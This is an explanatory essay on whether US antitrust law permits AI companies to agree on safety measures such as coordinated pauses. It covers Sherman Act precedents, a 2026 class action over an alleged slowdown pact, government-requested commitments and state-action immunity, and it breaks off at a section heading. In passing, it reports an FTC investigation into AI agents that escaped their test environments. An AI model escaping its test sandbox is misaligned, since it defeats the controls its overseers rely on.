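# Statutory exemptions and government-supervised coordination for AI safety agreements

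## Why might a safety agreement between AI companies need legal protection?

Antitrust law protects competition between companies. Its central statute in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 of the Act governs dealings between rivals and forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Congress wrote the Act against the industrial trusts of the day, but it applies to nearly every industry, including artificial intelligence.

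AI companies have begun to discuss, and sometimes make, safety agreements, which are agreements between competing developers to reduce risks from AI. A safety agreement may be only a promise to share news of accidents. The most far-reaching kind is coordinated delay, in which developers hold back or pause training, deployment or release together. Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the most reason to consider coordinated delay.

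Section 1 of the Sherman Act lets a developer that fears its own model delay it alone, but the developer would lose ground to its rivals, and one of them might create the same danger anyway. Amanda Askell and colleagues described this in 2019 as a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if everyone cooperated but each believes it would gain by defecting. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, called on every lab to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or stop for a while if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, treats that offer as the hard case for antitrust law, because a joint slowdown or pause might do the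 most for safety but is also the kind of cooperation most likely to lead to a case against the companies.

### The two tests under Section 1

Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw much ordinary business, because almost every contract restrains someone. Courts therefore ask whether a restraint is unreasonable, and they have two main ways to decide.

Courts decide most cases under the rule of reason. They look at the agreement's purpose and market effects, and weigh its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. This takes a lot of evidence and time, but it gives the companies a chance to justify the agreement.

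Under the per se rule they do not. Some agreements are illegal whatever their justification, and the classic ones are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. The Supreme Court gave its reason in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about television rights to college football: "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". A court that applies the rule saves itself the work of finding out what the agreement did. It also gives up the chance to notice that a particular agreement was harmless or useful. (Courts sometimes use a shortened "quick look" for arrangements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.)

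A coordinated delay looks like a limit on output, because competitors agree not to develop or sell something for some period. Much therefore depends on whether a court would apply the per se rule, and *NCAA* gives the companies some grounds to argue that it should not. The Court did not apply the rule to the college league, because teams that cannot agree on rules have no games to sell. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) draws a further exception from the same case, for types of arrangement with which judges have little experience. The sports exception fits AI badly, since a developer can sell a model without its rivals' consent. The exception for unfamiliar arrangements fits better, but companies that avoid the per se rule can still lose under the rule of reason, as the college league did.

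Both tests require an agreement. Two companies that watch each other and act alike without any understanding between them have not broken Section 1, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not enough to sustain a case. However, an agreement may be a violation by itself. In criminal cases, the Justice Department treats the agreement as the offense, and its prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone acted on it.

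### Who can sue

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can each bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's antitrust law. Businesses and individuals can also sue for damages, and according to the FTC, they bring most antitrust suits.

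Private plaintiffs have a strong incentive to sue. Under section 4 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 statute that supplements the Sherman Act, a plaintiff who wins recovers treble damages, or three times the proven loss. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month for an AI service, and a jury finds that a three-month delay made the service worth 5 percent less. Each subscriber would have lost $1 a month, for a total of $30 million over the three months, and trebling would bring the judgment to $90 million. Section 16 also lets private plaintiffs ask for an injunction.

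A supportive federal administration cannot remove the legal risk by promising not to enforce antitrust law against the companies. The Justice Department and the FTC can issue guidance on how they will apply the law, but it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and state attorneys general may take a different view. The two agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until 2024. In 2026 they opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several groups wrote to ask for some protection for safety work between AI labs. New guidelines would help a company's lawyers predict what the government will do, but would do much less to protect the company from a class action.

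Felstead thinks the risk of a lawsuit matters even for agreements that courts would eventually uphold. A company that signs could face years of litigation, with treble damages at stake and follow-on class actions, so many general counsels would advise against signing, whatever they thought of the merits.

### Which safety agreements carry the most risk

The legal risk of a safety agreement depends mostly on what the companies promise each other. A promise to stop building or selling something is riskier than a promise to talk, which leaves each company free to build and sell what it likes.

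Sharing safety information carries relatively little antitrust risk. If one developer tells another about a new way to trick models into ignoring their safeguards, the second can repair its own product and carry on competing. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing arrangement of this kind in March 2025. However, Felstead counts the exchange of competitively sensitive information among the main antitrust concerns, and a warning about a dangerous capability can easily reveal that an unreleased model exists, how good it is and roughly when it will be released. A company can remove some of these details, but doing so makes the warning less useful to its recipients.

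Joint testing carries somewhat more legal risk, but still not much if the companies promise nothing about the results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models and published its findings. Both tested only models that were already public. Felstead sees this as a shortcoming, since testing before release could catch problems earlier. But it would also show each company its rival's next product, so a cautious lawyer would like it less.

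For the upper end of the scale the most useful guide is a proposal that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023 under the title *Coordinated Pausing*. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further training of that model, pauses work on similar models and their deployment, and does not publish the related research.
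3. The other developers receive notice of the failure, and they too pause development and deployment of similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyze the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step is the awkward one in antitrust terms. A company that has failed no test stops work because a competitor has.

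Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to put the scheme into practice, and Felstead analyzes the legal risk of each. In the first, developers make no commitments and pause only under public pressure. This raises little legal concern because there is no agreement, but it relies on the same goodwill that produced nothing in 2023. In the second, a law or regulation orders the pause, and a company that obeys a legal order has not conspired with anyone. The legal risk lies in the other two versions.

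One possible arrangement uses a mutual auditor. Developers sign nothing with each other, but each signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tests everyone's frontier models. Each developer commits to pause if the auditor reports that any participating company's model has failed, including its own. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion, because the companies could then reasonably argue that the rule of reason applies. However, the separate contracts offer only limited protection, because one company's failure still reduces another's output, which is how a coordinated restraint works.

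A direct pausing agreement carries the most legal risk of the four. The developers contract with each other to commission a third party to run the tests, to notify the other signatories if they fail, and to pause until they meet the thresholds. A court could well treat this as a naked limit on output between competitors and condemn it per se. Good intentions would not help, and they would not help with other classic antitrust offenses either. For example, two developers who agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research would still be fixing prices.

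In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could decide to stop on its own, but assisting presumably needs the other company's consent. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so a unilateral promise could become an agreement not to compete. The conditions are so loosely defined that this may never happen.

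The features that make a direct agreement workable also make it legally vulnerable. A pause holds only if each company believes the others have stopped, which requires firm commitments, a duty to notify, some means of checking, and consequences for cheating. In an ordinary conspiracy case, the plaintiff struggles to prove that an agreement existed because the conspirators kept it out of writing. Here, as Felstead points out, the companies would have put the agreement and its terms in writing themselves. Price cartels also need to detect and punish cheating, so these provisions might look familiar to a judge. Dropping verification would leave less evidence, but then nobody would have reason to trust the pause.

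### Can the companies argue that competition is dangerous?

Even if the companies persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason, the court might well refuse to consider their argument that the delay prevented a catastrophe.

A safety agreement between AI companies might need legal protection because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had an ethical rule that barred its members from competing for jobs on price. The association defended the rule on safety grounds, arguing that engineers who undercut each other would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defense and called it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and companies cannot escape that decision by showing that competition is bad for their particular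 industry. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs effects on competition, so it cannot count a public safety benefit that comes from having less competition.

An argument for coordinated delay can closely resemble the engineers' argument. The companies claim that racing each other makes each of them careless, and that the remedy is to race less.

Felstead allows that frontier AI may be different in kind, because the possible harms are catastrophic, widespread, and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test. The point about bystanders seems the weaker part of this argument, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who had no part in hiring the engineer, and the Supreme Court still rejected the engineers' safety argument. The size of the harm and the design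 of the agreement are better distinctions. The engineers banned price competition on every job, safe or unsafe, whereas a pause triggered by a failed test would leave competition alone the rest of the time. It is uncertain whether either distinction would persuade a judge, and a company that relied on one would be asking a trial court to recognize an exception to a Supreme Court precedent.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

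On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Their complaint has a single count, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and asks for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

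The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the rate at which they improve their models. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) sets out their chronology. On the morning of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for "industry-wide coordination" that would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Within about an hour, Elon Musk reposted it with the words "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI then publicly agreed and committed his company to the first step of the plan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. Two days later, Altman wrote that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

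The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and a working group that they say had met regularly since that month. They add that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the three companies had been working together for several weeks. Levine's account of these contacts does not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against it seems to rest heavily on Musk's post.

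The plaintiffs rely entirely on public evidence. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, and that they present this as a strength, calling the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the companies' interest in legal protection as evidence. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and that Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs present Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead anyway as proof of intent. This is a problem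 for any company that wants to ask whether its plans are lawful before carrying them out.

The plaintiffs do not say that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they may not need to. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, argues that AI will escape human control if profit-seeking companies govern its safety through private agreements.

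Antitrust plaintiffs normally claim that a price rose, but here the price did not change. The plaintiffs say that a subscription buys access to the seller's best models and to steady improvements, so if the companies agree to slow those improvements, subscribers pay the same money for less. They call this a quality-adjusted overcharge. They concede that the effect has not yet shown up in any product, because development takes months and the alleged agreement dates from September, but they argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. The concession probably hurts the claim for damages more than the claim for an injunction, which concerns future harm. The case is also vulnerable on whether there was an agreement at all. A court may decide that several executives who praised an essay on the same day were expressing an opinion without promising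 each other anything.

No judge had ruled on any of this by 3 October 2026, the date of the latest report on the case. The plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other three companies' responses on 15 October. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, was scheduled for 23 December.

### A 90-day agreement as a test case

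The statements in *Buist* are too vague to show what legal protection would have to cover, so suppose instead that three frontier developers sign a more definite contract. Each agrees to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back for 90 days any model of its own that fails.

This arrangement is milder than Alaga and Schuett's scheme. A developer whose model passes can release it immediately, even if both rivals' models have failed. The delay applies only in narrow circumstances and ends at a fixed point. A defense lawyer would emphasize these features in arguing that a court should apply the rule of reason.

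An agreement between AI developers to wait 90 days before releasing a model is still a coordinated delay. Each developer could have adopted the same rule by itself with very little antitrust risk, but the contract adds a promise to competitors not to sell during that time. A customer who would have had a model in March and gets it in June could sue on much the same theory as the *Buist* plaintiffs. The signed contract would be evidence of the agreement, and the companies would have to argue that the delay was reasonable, with *Professional Engineers* as precedent against them.

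The *Buist* plaintiffs state in their complaint that no waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the conduct. A waiver, an exemption and agency compulsion are thus among the things that might protect a safety agreement. People often use "safe harbor" for any rule that specifies in advance which conduct is protected, but the law uses narrower terms. An exemption is a provision in a statute that takes specified conduct outside the antitrust laws, while immunity is protection that courts infer from state or federal regulation. An affirmative defense gives companies less assurance than either, because the accused company must plead and prove it.

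| Possible route | Who would have to act | What the 90-day agreement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Government request | Federal or state officials | A request to make the agreement, and a court willing to treat that request as a defense |
| State supervision | A state legislature and state officials | A state policy behind the agreement, and active supervision by officials who can reject or change what the companies do, and who use that power |
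| Federal regulation | Congress and a federal agency | A rule that orders the delay, or regulation from which courts infer immunity |
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The federal executive branch and the companies | Government approval under the Act, and an affirmative defense if someone sues |
| Exemption | Congress | A statute that covers delay as well as talk; the Schiff–Banks bill of July 2026 is the current candidate |

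## Does it protect companies that a government asked for the agreement?

If a White House official called the three developers in the 90-day example and asked them to sign, the request would protect them a little. Prosecutors would find it awkward to charge companies for doing what the administration wanted, and the companies could argue that a prosecution was unfair. But the Justice Department can bring criminal antitrust charges up to five years after the conduct, which is longer than a presidential term, so a new administration might decide to prosecute. Subscribers and state attorneys general could sue immediately, and the official's request would not give the companies immunity from those suits.

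### The oil companies and their "dancing partners"

The main precedent is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), known mainly for its strict rule against price-fixing. In the early 1930s, oil from new fields had flooded the market, and small refiners with nowhere to store their gasoline sold it for whatever they could get. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write codes of fair competition and exempted conduct under an approved code from the antitrust laws. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, administered the oil industry's code, and in 1934 he asked Charles Arnott, a vice president of Socony-Vacuum, to lead an effort to stabilize gasoline prices. Early the next year, the major oil companies went further by pairing up with small refiners and buying their surplus gasoline every month. This kept cheap gasoline off the market and raised prices across the Midwest.

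When the Justice Department prosecuted, the companies argued that federal officials had known about the buying programs and gone along with them. The Supreme Court restored the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals. Justice William Douglas wrote that it made no difference whether officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because Congress had created a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies had not used it. If informal approval were enough, he reasoned, "virtual volunteers" would set national policy in place of Congress. He added that even a formal approval would have lapsed in June 1935, when the statute authorizing it expired.

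AI developers who relied on a telephone call would have much the same problem. Congress has already let the executive branch approve some agreements between competitors under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, and a court could ask why the developers had not used that process.

Companies are better protected when the government has told them what to do. In the 1990s Network Solutions kept the central registry of internet domain names under an agreement with the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. A would-be competitor, Name.Space, asked it to add hundreds of new endings alongside ".com". The agency instructed Network Solutions not to, and Name.Space sued under the Sherman Act. In 2000 the federal appeals court in New York held that Network Solutions was immune because it had acted on the terms of its agreement with the government. The court also said that government contractors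 have no general immunity. A developer with a federal contract that required a 90-day delay might be able to use this case, but one that had only been asked to delay probably could not.

### Asking for a law, and acting before there is one

Companies are much safer when they ask a government to act than when a government asks them for an agreement. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, lets competitors jointly seek government action without breaking the antitrust laws, even if they want that action because it will hurt a rival.

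In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a group of railroads had paid for a publicity campaign against long-distance trucking, partly through citizens' groups that looked independent. They wanted laws that would hold the truckers back. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, because the government needs to hear what people want and people have a right to tell it. (The protection does not extend to a "sham", such as a baseless lawsuit that a company files only to burden a competitor.)

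*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) shows the limit of this protection. A small coal company accused the miners' union and the large coal companies of trying to drive small mines out of business. As part of the alleged scheme, the union and the large companies had persuaded the secretary of labor to set a high minimum wage for firms that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. The Court held that this lobbying was lawful, but it did not extend the same protection to an alleged private agreement that the union would impose the large companies' wage scale on the small ones, whether or not they could afford it.

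Three frontier developers could therefore write to Congress together and ask for a law that makes every developer wait 90 days after a failed test. Even the *Buist* plaintiffs accept that they could also ask for an antitrust exemption. But they would risk antitrust liability if they began the joint delay while Congress was still considering the letter.

Describing the delay as part of the petition would not help. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in the District of Columbia's criminal courts stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within about two weeks. The Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this was a price-fixing boycott and illegal per se, although many people thought the fees were far too low. The railroads had asked the government to impose a restraint, whereas the lawyers had imposed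 one themselves to get what they wanted. Developers who jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety law would look more like the lawyers.

Companies can also face antitrust liability for how they influence private standards, even standards that governments usually adopt. Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. State and local governments routinely turned the association's electrical code into law, so the steel companies argued that they had in effect been petitioning the government. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had their own business interests. AI developers who write safety standards together cannot assume that *Noerr-Pennington* covers them merely because officials may later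 adopt the result.

### The family viewing hour

In the 1970s, American broadcasters agreed to restrict their programming after informal pressure from their regulator. Congressional committees had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses television stations, to do something about televised sex and violence. Its chairman, Richard Wiley, doubted that the Commission could lawfully write rules about program content, so in November 1974 he met the heads of the three national networks and pressed them to act themselves. In early 1975 the National Association of Broadcasters, their trade group, added a "family viewing" rule to its television code. From that September, stations that followed the code would show nothing unsuitable for a family audience in the first hour of prime time or the hour before it.

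The rule hurt the people who made programs for adults. CBS moved *All in the Family*, one of the most popular comedies in the country, out of its early Saturday slot. The company that produced the show, the Writers Guild and other Hollywood unions sued the FCC, the networks and the association.

A federal judge in Los Angeles ruled for the plaintiffs in *Writers Guild v. FCC* (1976). He found that Wiley had threatened the industry with regulatory action and that the networks had given up their own judgment about what to broadcast. He held that the government and the broadcasters had both violated the First Amendment. Any network could independently choose to keep the family hour, but the industry could not enforce it as a group.

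In 1979 an appeals court vacated the ruling, holding that the FCC should have considered the complaint first. The FCC did so and concluded in 1983 that its chairman had persuaded the broadcasters without coercing them. *Writers Guild* is therefore weak authority today, and it was never a Sherman Act decision. It is still a useful warning, because the networks did roughly what the regulator wanted and then spent years as its co-defendants. The government pressure also gave the plaintiffs a constitutional claim they could not have brought against a purely private agreement. It is unsettled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, but a developer fighting an informal federal request to delay a release would probably argue that it does.

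In 1979 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit over advertising rules in the broadcasters' code. In 1982 another federal judge held that one of them, which barred advertisers from promoting two or more products in a commercial shorter than a minute, was illegal per se. The association settled and gave up the code. When Congress wanted the networks to cooperate against television violence, it passed a three-year antitrust exemption in 1990 rather than relying on a chairman's meetings. The networks announced joint standards under the exemption in 1992.

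### The carmakers' deal with California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW announced a deal with the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, to cut the emissions of their new cars nationwide by about 3.7 percent a year until 2026. The Trump administration was then planning to freeze the federal standards, and on 21 August the president attacked the deal on Twitter. A week later the Justice Department's Antitrust Division wrote to the four companies that it was investigating whether they had broken competition law.

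The antitrust theory had some basis, because if four competitors agree among themselves on how clean their cars will be, they also agree not to sell certain cars that some customers would like to buy. Much depended on whether each company had made its own bargain with California or the four had first settled on a common position about what they would build. The companies could have invoked *Noerr-Pennington* for their talks with the state. They might also have argued that the state's part in the deal protected them, which raises the separate question of state supervision.

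These defenses were never tested in court, because the Division closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. That June, John Elias, a Division official, told the House Judiciary Committee that the Division's political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after the president's tweets. Makan Delrahim, who ran the Division, denied that politics had played a part. In August 2020, California completed the deal through a separate binding agreement with each company. Volvo had joined by then.

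The closed inquiry set no precedent, so other companies can learn little about the law from it. It does show that one government can investigate an agreement that another requested. An AI developer that delayed a release at California's request might have to justify the delay to federal officials. Signing separate agreements was a sensible precaution, since each carmaker could point to a document that contained only promises to the state, not to its rivals.

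### The AI commitments of 2023 and 2024

Governments have also collected safety promises from AI companies, and so far they have done it without offering any antitrust protection.

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to guard unreleased weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to help people recognize AI-generated content. The commitments had no enforcement mechanism and were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might have had a case against a company that broke its public promises.

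The White House described the commitments as consistent with existing law and gave the companies no waiver. They had little need for one, because a company can test its own models and secure its own weights without help from its competitors. Two of the promises did require rivals to deal with each other, though no company promised to hold back a product. The companies agreed to share information about risks and to set up or join a forum to develop common safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days later.

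The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, came closer to that. Sixteen companies signed at first, including most of the American frontier developers, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would treat as intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

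Under the Seoul text, each company draws its own line, applies it to its own models and stays free to release while another company holds back, so any delay is not coordinated, though it may sound that way. A plaintiff could still argue that sixteen companies promised on the same day to withhold products, but would have to explain why their promises differed. The text provided no penalties and no antitrust protection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025, so some signatories missed the deadline, apparently without consequence.

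### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The latest promises came on 29 September 2026, eleven days after the *Buist* plaintiffs filed their suit, when President Trump and six executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Their refusal would make it hard for the other companies to claim that the government had forced them.

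webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The companies begin from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems.
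2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

These promises are mild in antitrust terms because each company audits itself, with help from an outsider it chooses, and none agrees to delay anything. The auditors need not apply the same test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an audit or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and has an interest in stricter rules, but the objection is fair. This looseness makes the accord weak as a safety measure, but it also makes it fairly safe under Section 1, because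 each company still decides for itself what is good enough.

The companies also agreed to meet with each other regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Courts usually judge standard-setting under the rule of reason, and a standard for how to test a model would probably survive. A standard for when a model may be released would be much riskier legally. Under *Allied Tube*, the president's signature on the accord would not make the companies' meetings count as petitioning.

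No account of the text mentions antitrust protection, and the accord contains no penalties. The president called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the government had announced no enforcement mechanism, and quotes Huang as saying that the developers were "moving together as one". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling the document "an accord that the whole industry could come to". The executives were trying to reassure the public, but the *Buist* plaintiffs built their case from remarks like these. A defense lawyer would rather cite NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), which reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps, because this suggests that each had its own reasons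 for them.

At the signing, the president promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he gave the work to a new Super Intelligence Force, which answers to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

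In early December, after a meeting with the Force, the companies accepted dates for carrying out their promises. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first meeting of its board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

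The Force had no budget and no authority from Congress when the president created it, as Stan reported at the time. Under *Socony-Vacuum*, a body without such authority cannot grant immunity, however senior its members are. Ferguson, the vice chairman, helps oversee the companies' cooperation, but the FTC under him has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. That investigation is not about antitrust, but Ferguson's presence at a meeting would not stop the FTC from bringing an antitrust case over what the companies agreed there.

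### When a promise to the government becomes a promise to a rival

A court deciding whether a set of commitments was an agreement between competitors would look at the document's terms rather than its title. Each of the following changes would make a commitment look more like a bargain between the companies.

| Term | As a promise to the government | As a promise between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A company is bound whatever the others do | A company is bound only while the others comply |
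| Threshold | Each company sets its own limit, or an official proposes one | The companies settle a limit together |
| Trigger | A company's own model fails | A rival's model fails |
| Reporting | Results go to officials | Results or release dates go to competitors |
| Sanction | Public criticism, or an FTC case over a deceptive claim | The other companies resume work, or penalize the one that broke ranks |

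Whether each company's promise depends on the others' probably matters most. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The makers didn't want to lose those sales to each other, so the retailer passed assurances between them that their competitors would do the same. The FTC treated this as an agreement among the toy makers, although each had dealt with the retailer, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2000. An official who told each AI developer "the others will wait if you will" could create the same kind of agreement among the developers.

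A court may find an agreement even if the companies never exchange assurances. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a chain of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients. He asked them to make other cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films that had finished their first run. The distributors largely went along, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to establish a conspiracy, because each knew the plan needed everyone and took part. A court could view a White House letter to six AI companies similarly.

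AI companies could reasonably reply that each of them has an obvious reason to please the president whether or not its rivals do. A distributor that raised its terms alone, by contrast, would have lost business, so its compliance made little sense unless it expected the others to follow. After *Twombly*, evidence that several companies gave the same answer to the same official may not be enough to sustain a case. This defense is stronger for agreeing to an audit than for delaying a release. Hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer little, but one that holds back its best model while competitors sell theirs could lose a lot of business, and a court would wonder what it had been told about its competitors' plans.

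### The 90-day agreement after a request

If the three developers signed their 90-day contract in response to the White House call, they would be close to the oil companies' position, because the official would have had no power to exempt them. Such a call is also unlikely under this administration, since President Trump has rejected a slowdown. The developers would be no better protected if they adopted the 90-day rule as a "best practice" at one of the accord's regular meetings, because that would be the same agreement in a less formal form.

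The three developers could instead replace the contract with separate letters to the government, each committing only its sender to the 90-day rule. No letter would mention the other companies or make the commitment depend on what they do. The official should propose the test and the 90 days, so that the matching terms can be explained without an agreement among the developers. The official should not carry drafts or assurances from one company to another. The government could publish the letters once it had all three. A subscriber could still sue, but would have trouble showing that the developers had agreed with each other.

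The letters would be legally safer because they give each developer less to rely on. A company could withdraw its letter on the day a rival released a better model, and its competitors could do nothing about it. The FTC might pursue a company that kept the promise on its website while secretly breaking it, but probably not one that announced a change of policy and then released the model. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, with no promise from anyone else. A developer will therefore sometimes hold back a model on its own, but the three developers wanted a contract for the occasions when one of them would not.

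## Can a US state shield safety agreements?

A state legislature can shield a private agreement among the three developers from the Sherman Act. To do so, it must pass a law that replaces competition with regulation in some part of the economy, and state officials must really control the agreement. Lawyers call this protection state-action immunity, and a White House official cannot grant it over the telephone. California and New York both have laws on frontier AI, but neither state has offered developers this immunity.

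### Raisins and wine

The doctrine comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California program that restricted raisin sales. In 1940 California grew almost all the raisins eaten in the United States, and the program let each grower sell only 30 percent of the crop freely. The rest went into pools that kept supply down and prices up. Growers proposed the program and voted on it, but a state commission had to approve it and the state could punish violators. The Court assumed that the same scheme would have been illegal if the growers had set it up by contract. The law professor Volokh gives two reasons for the decision: the Congress that passed the Sherman Act in 1890 surely had not meant to control the sovereign acts of states, and respect for federalism supported the same result. But the Court warned that a state cannot give people immunity just by authorizing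 them to violate the Act.

In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court turned that warning into a two-part test. The restraint must be "clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy", and the state must actively supervise it. California made wine producers file resale prices with the state and penalized wholesalers who sold for less. The policy was clear enough, but the Court refused immunity because the state enforced whatever prices the producers chose, and no official set them or reviewed whether they were reasonable.

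A state does not have to compel conduct in order to shield it. In *Southern Motor Carriers v. United States* (1985), the Court gave immunity to trucking companies that jointly proposed rates under state laws that allowed but did not require the practice. A state could therefore permit the 90-day agreement and let the developers decide whether to sign. However, the Court said that a state agency cannot confer immunity on its own authority, so the policy has to come from the legislature.

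### A power to regulate is not a policy against competition

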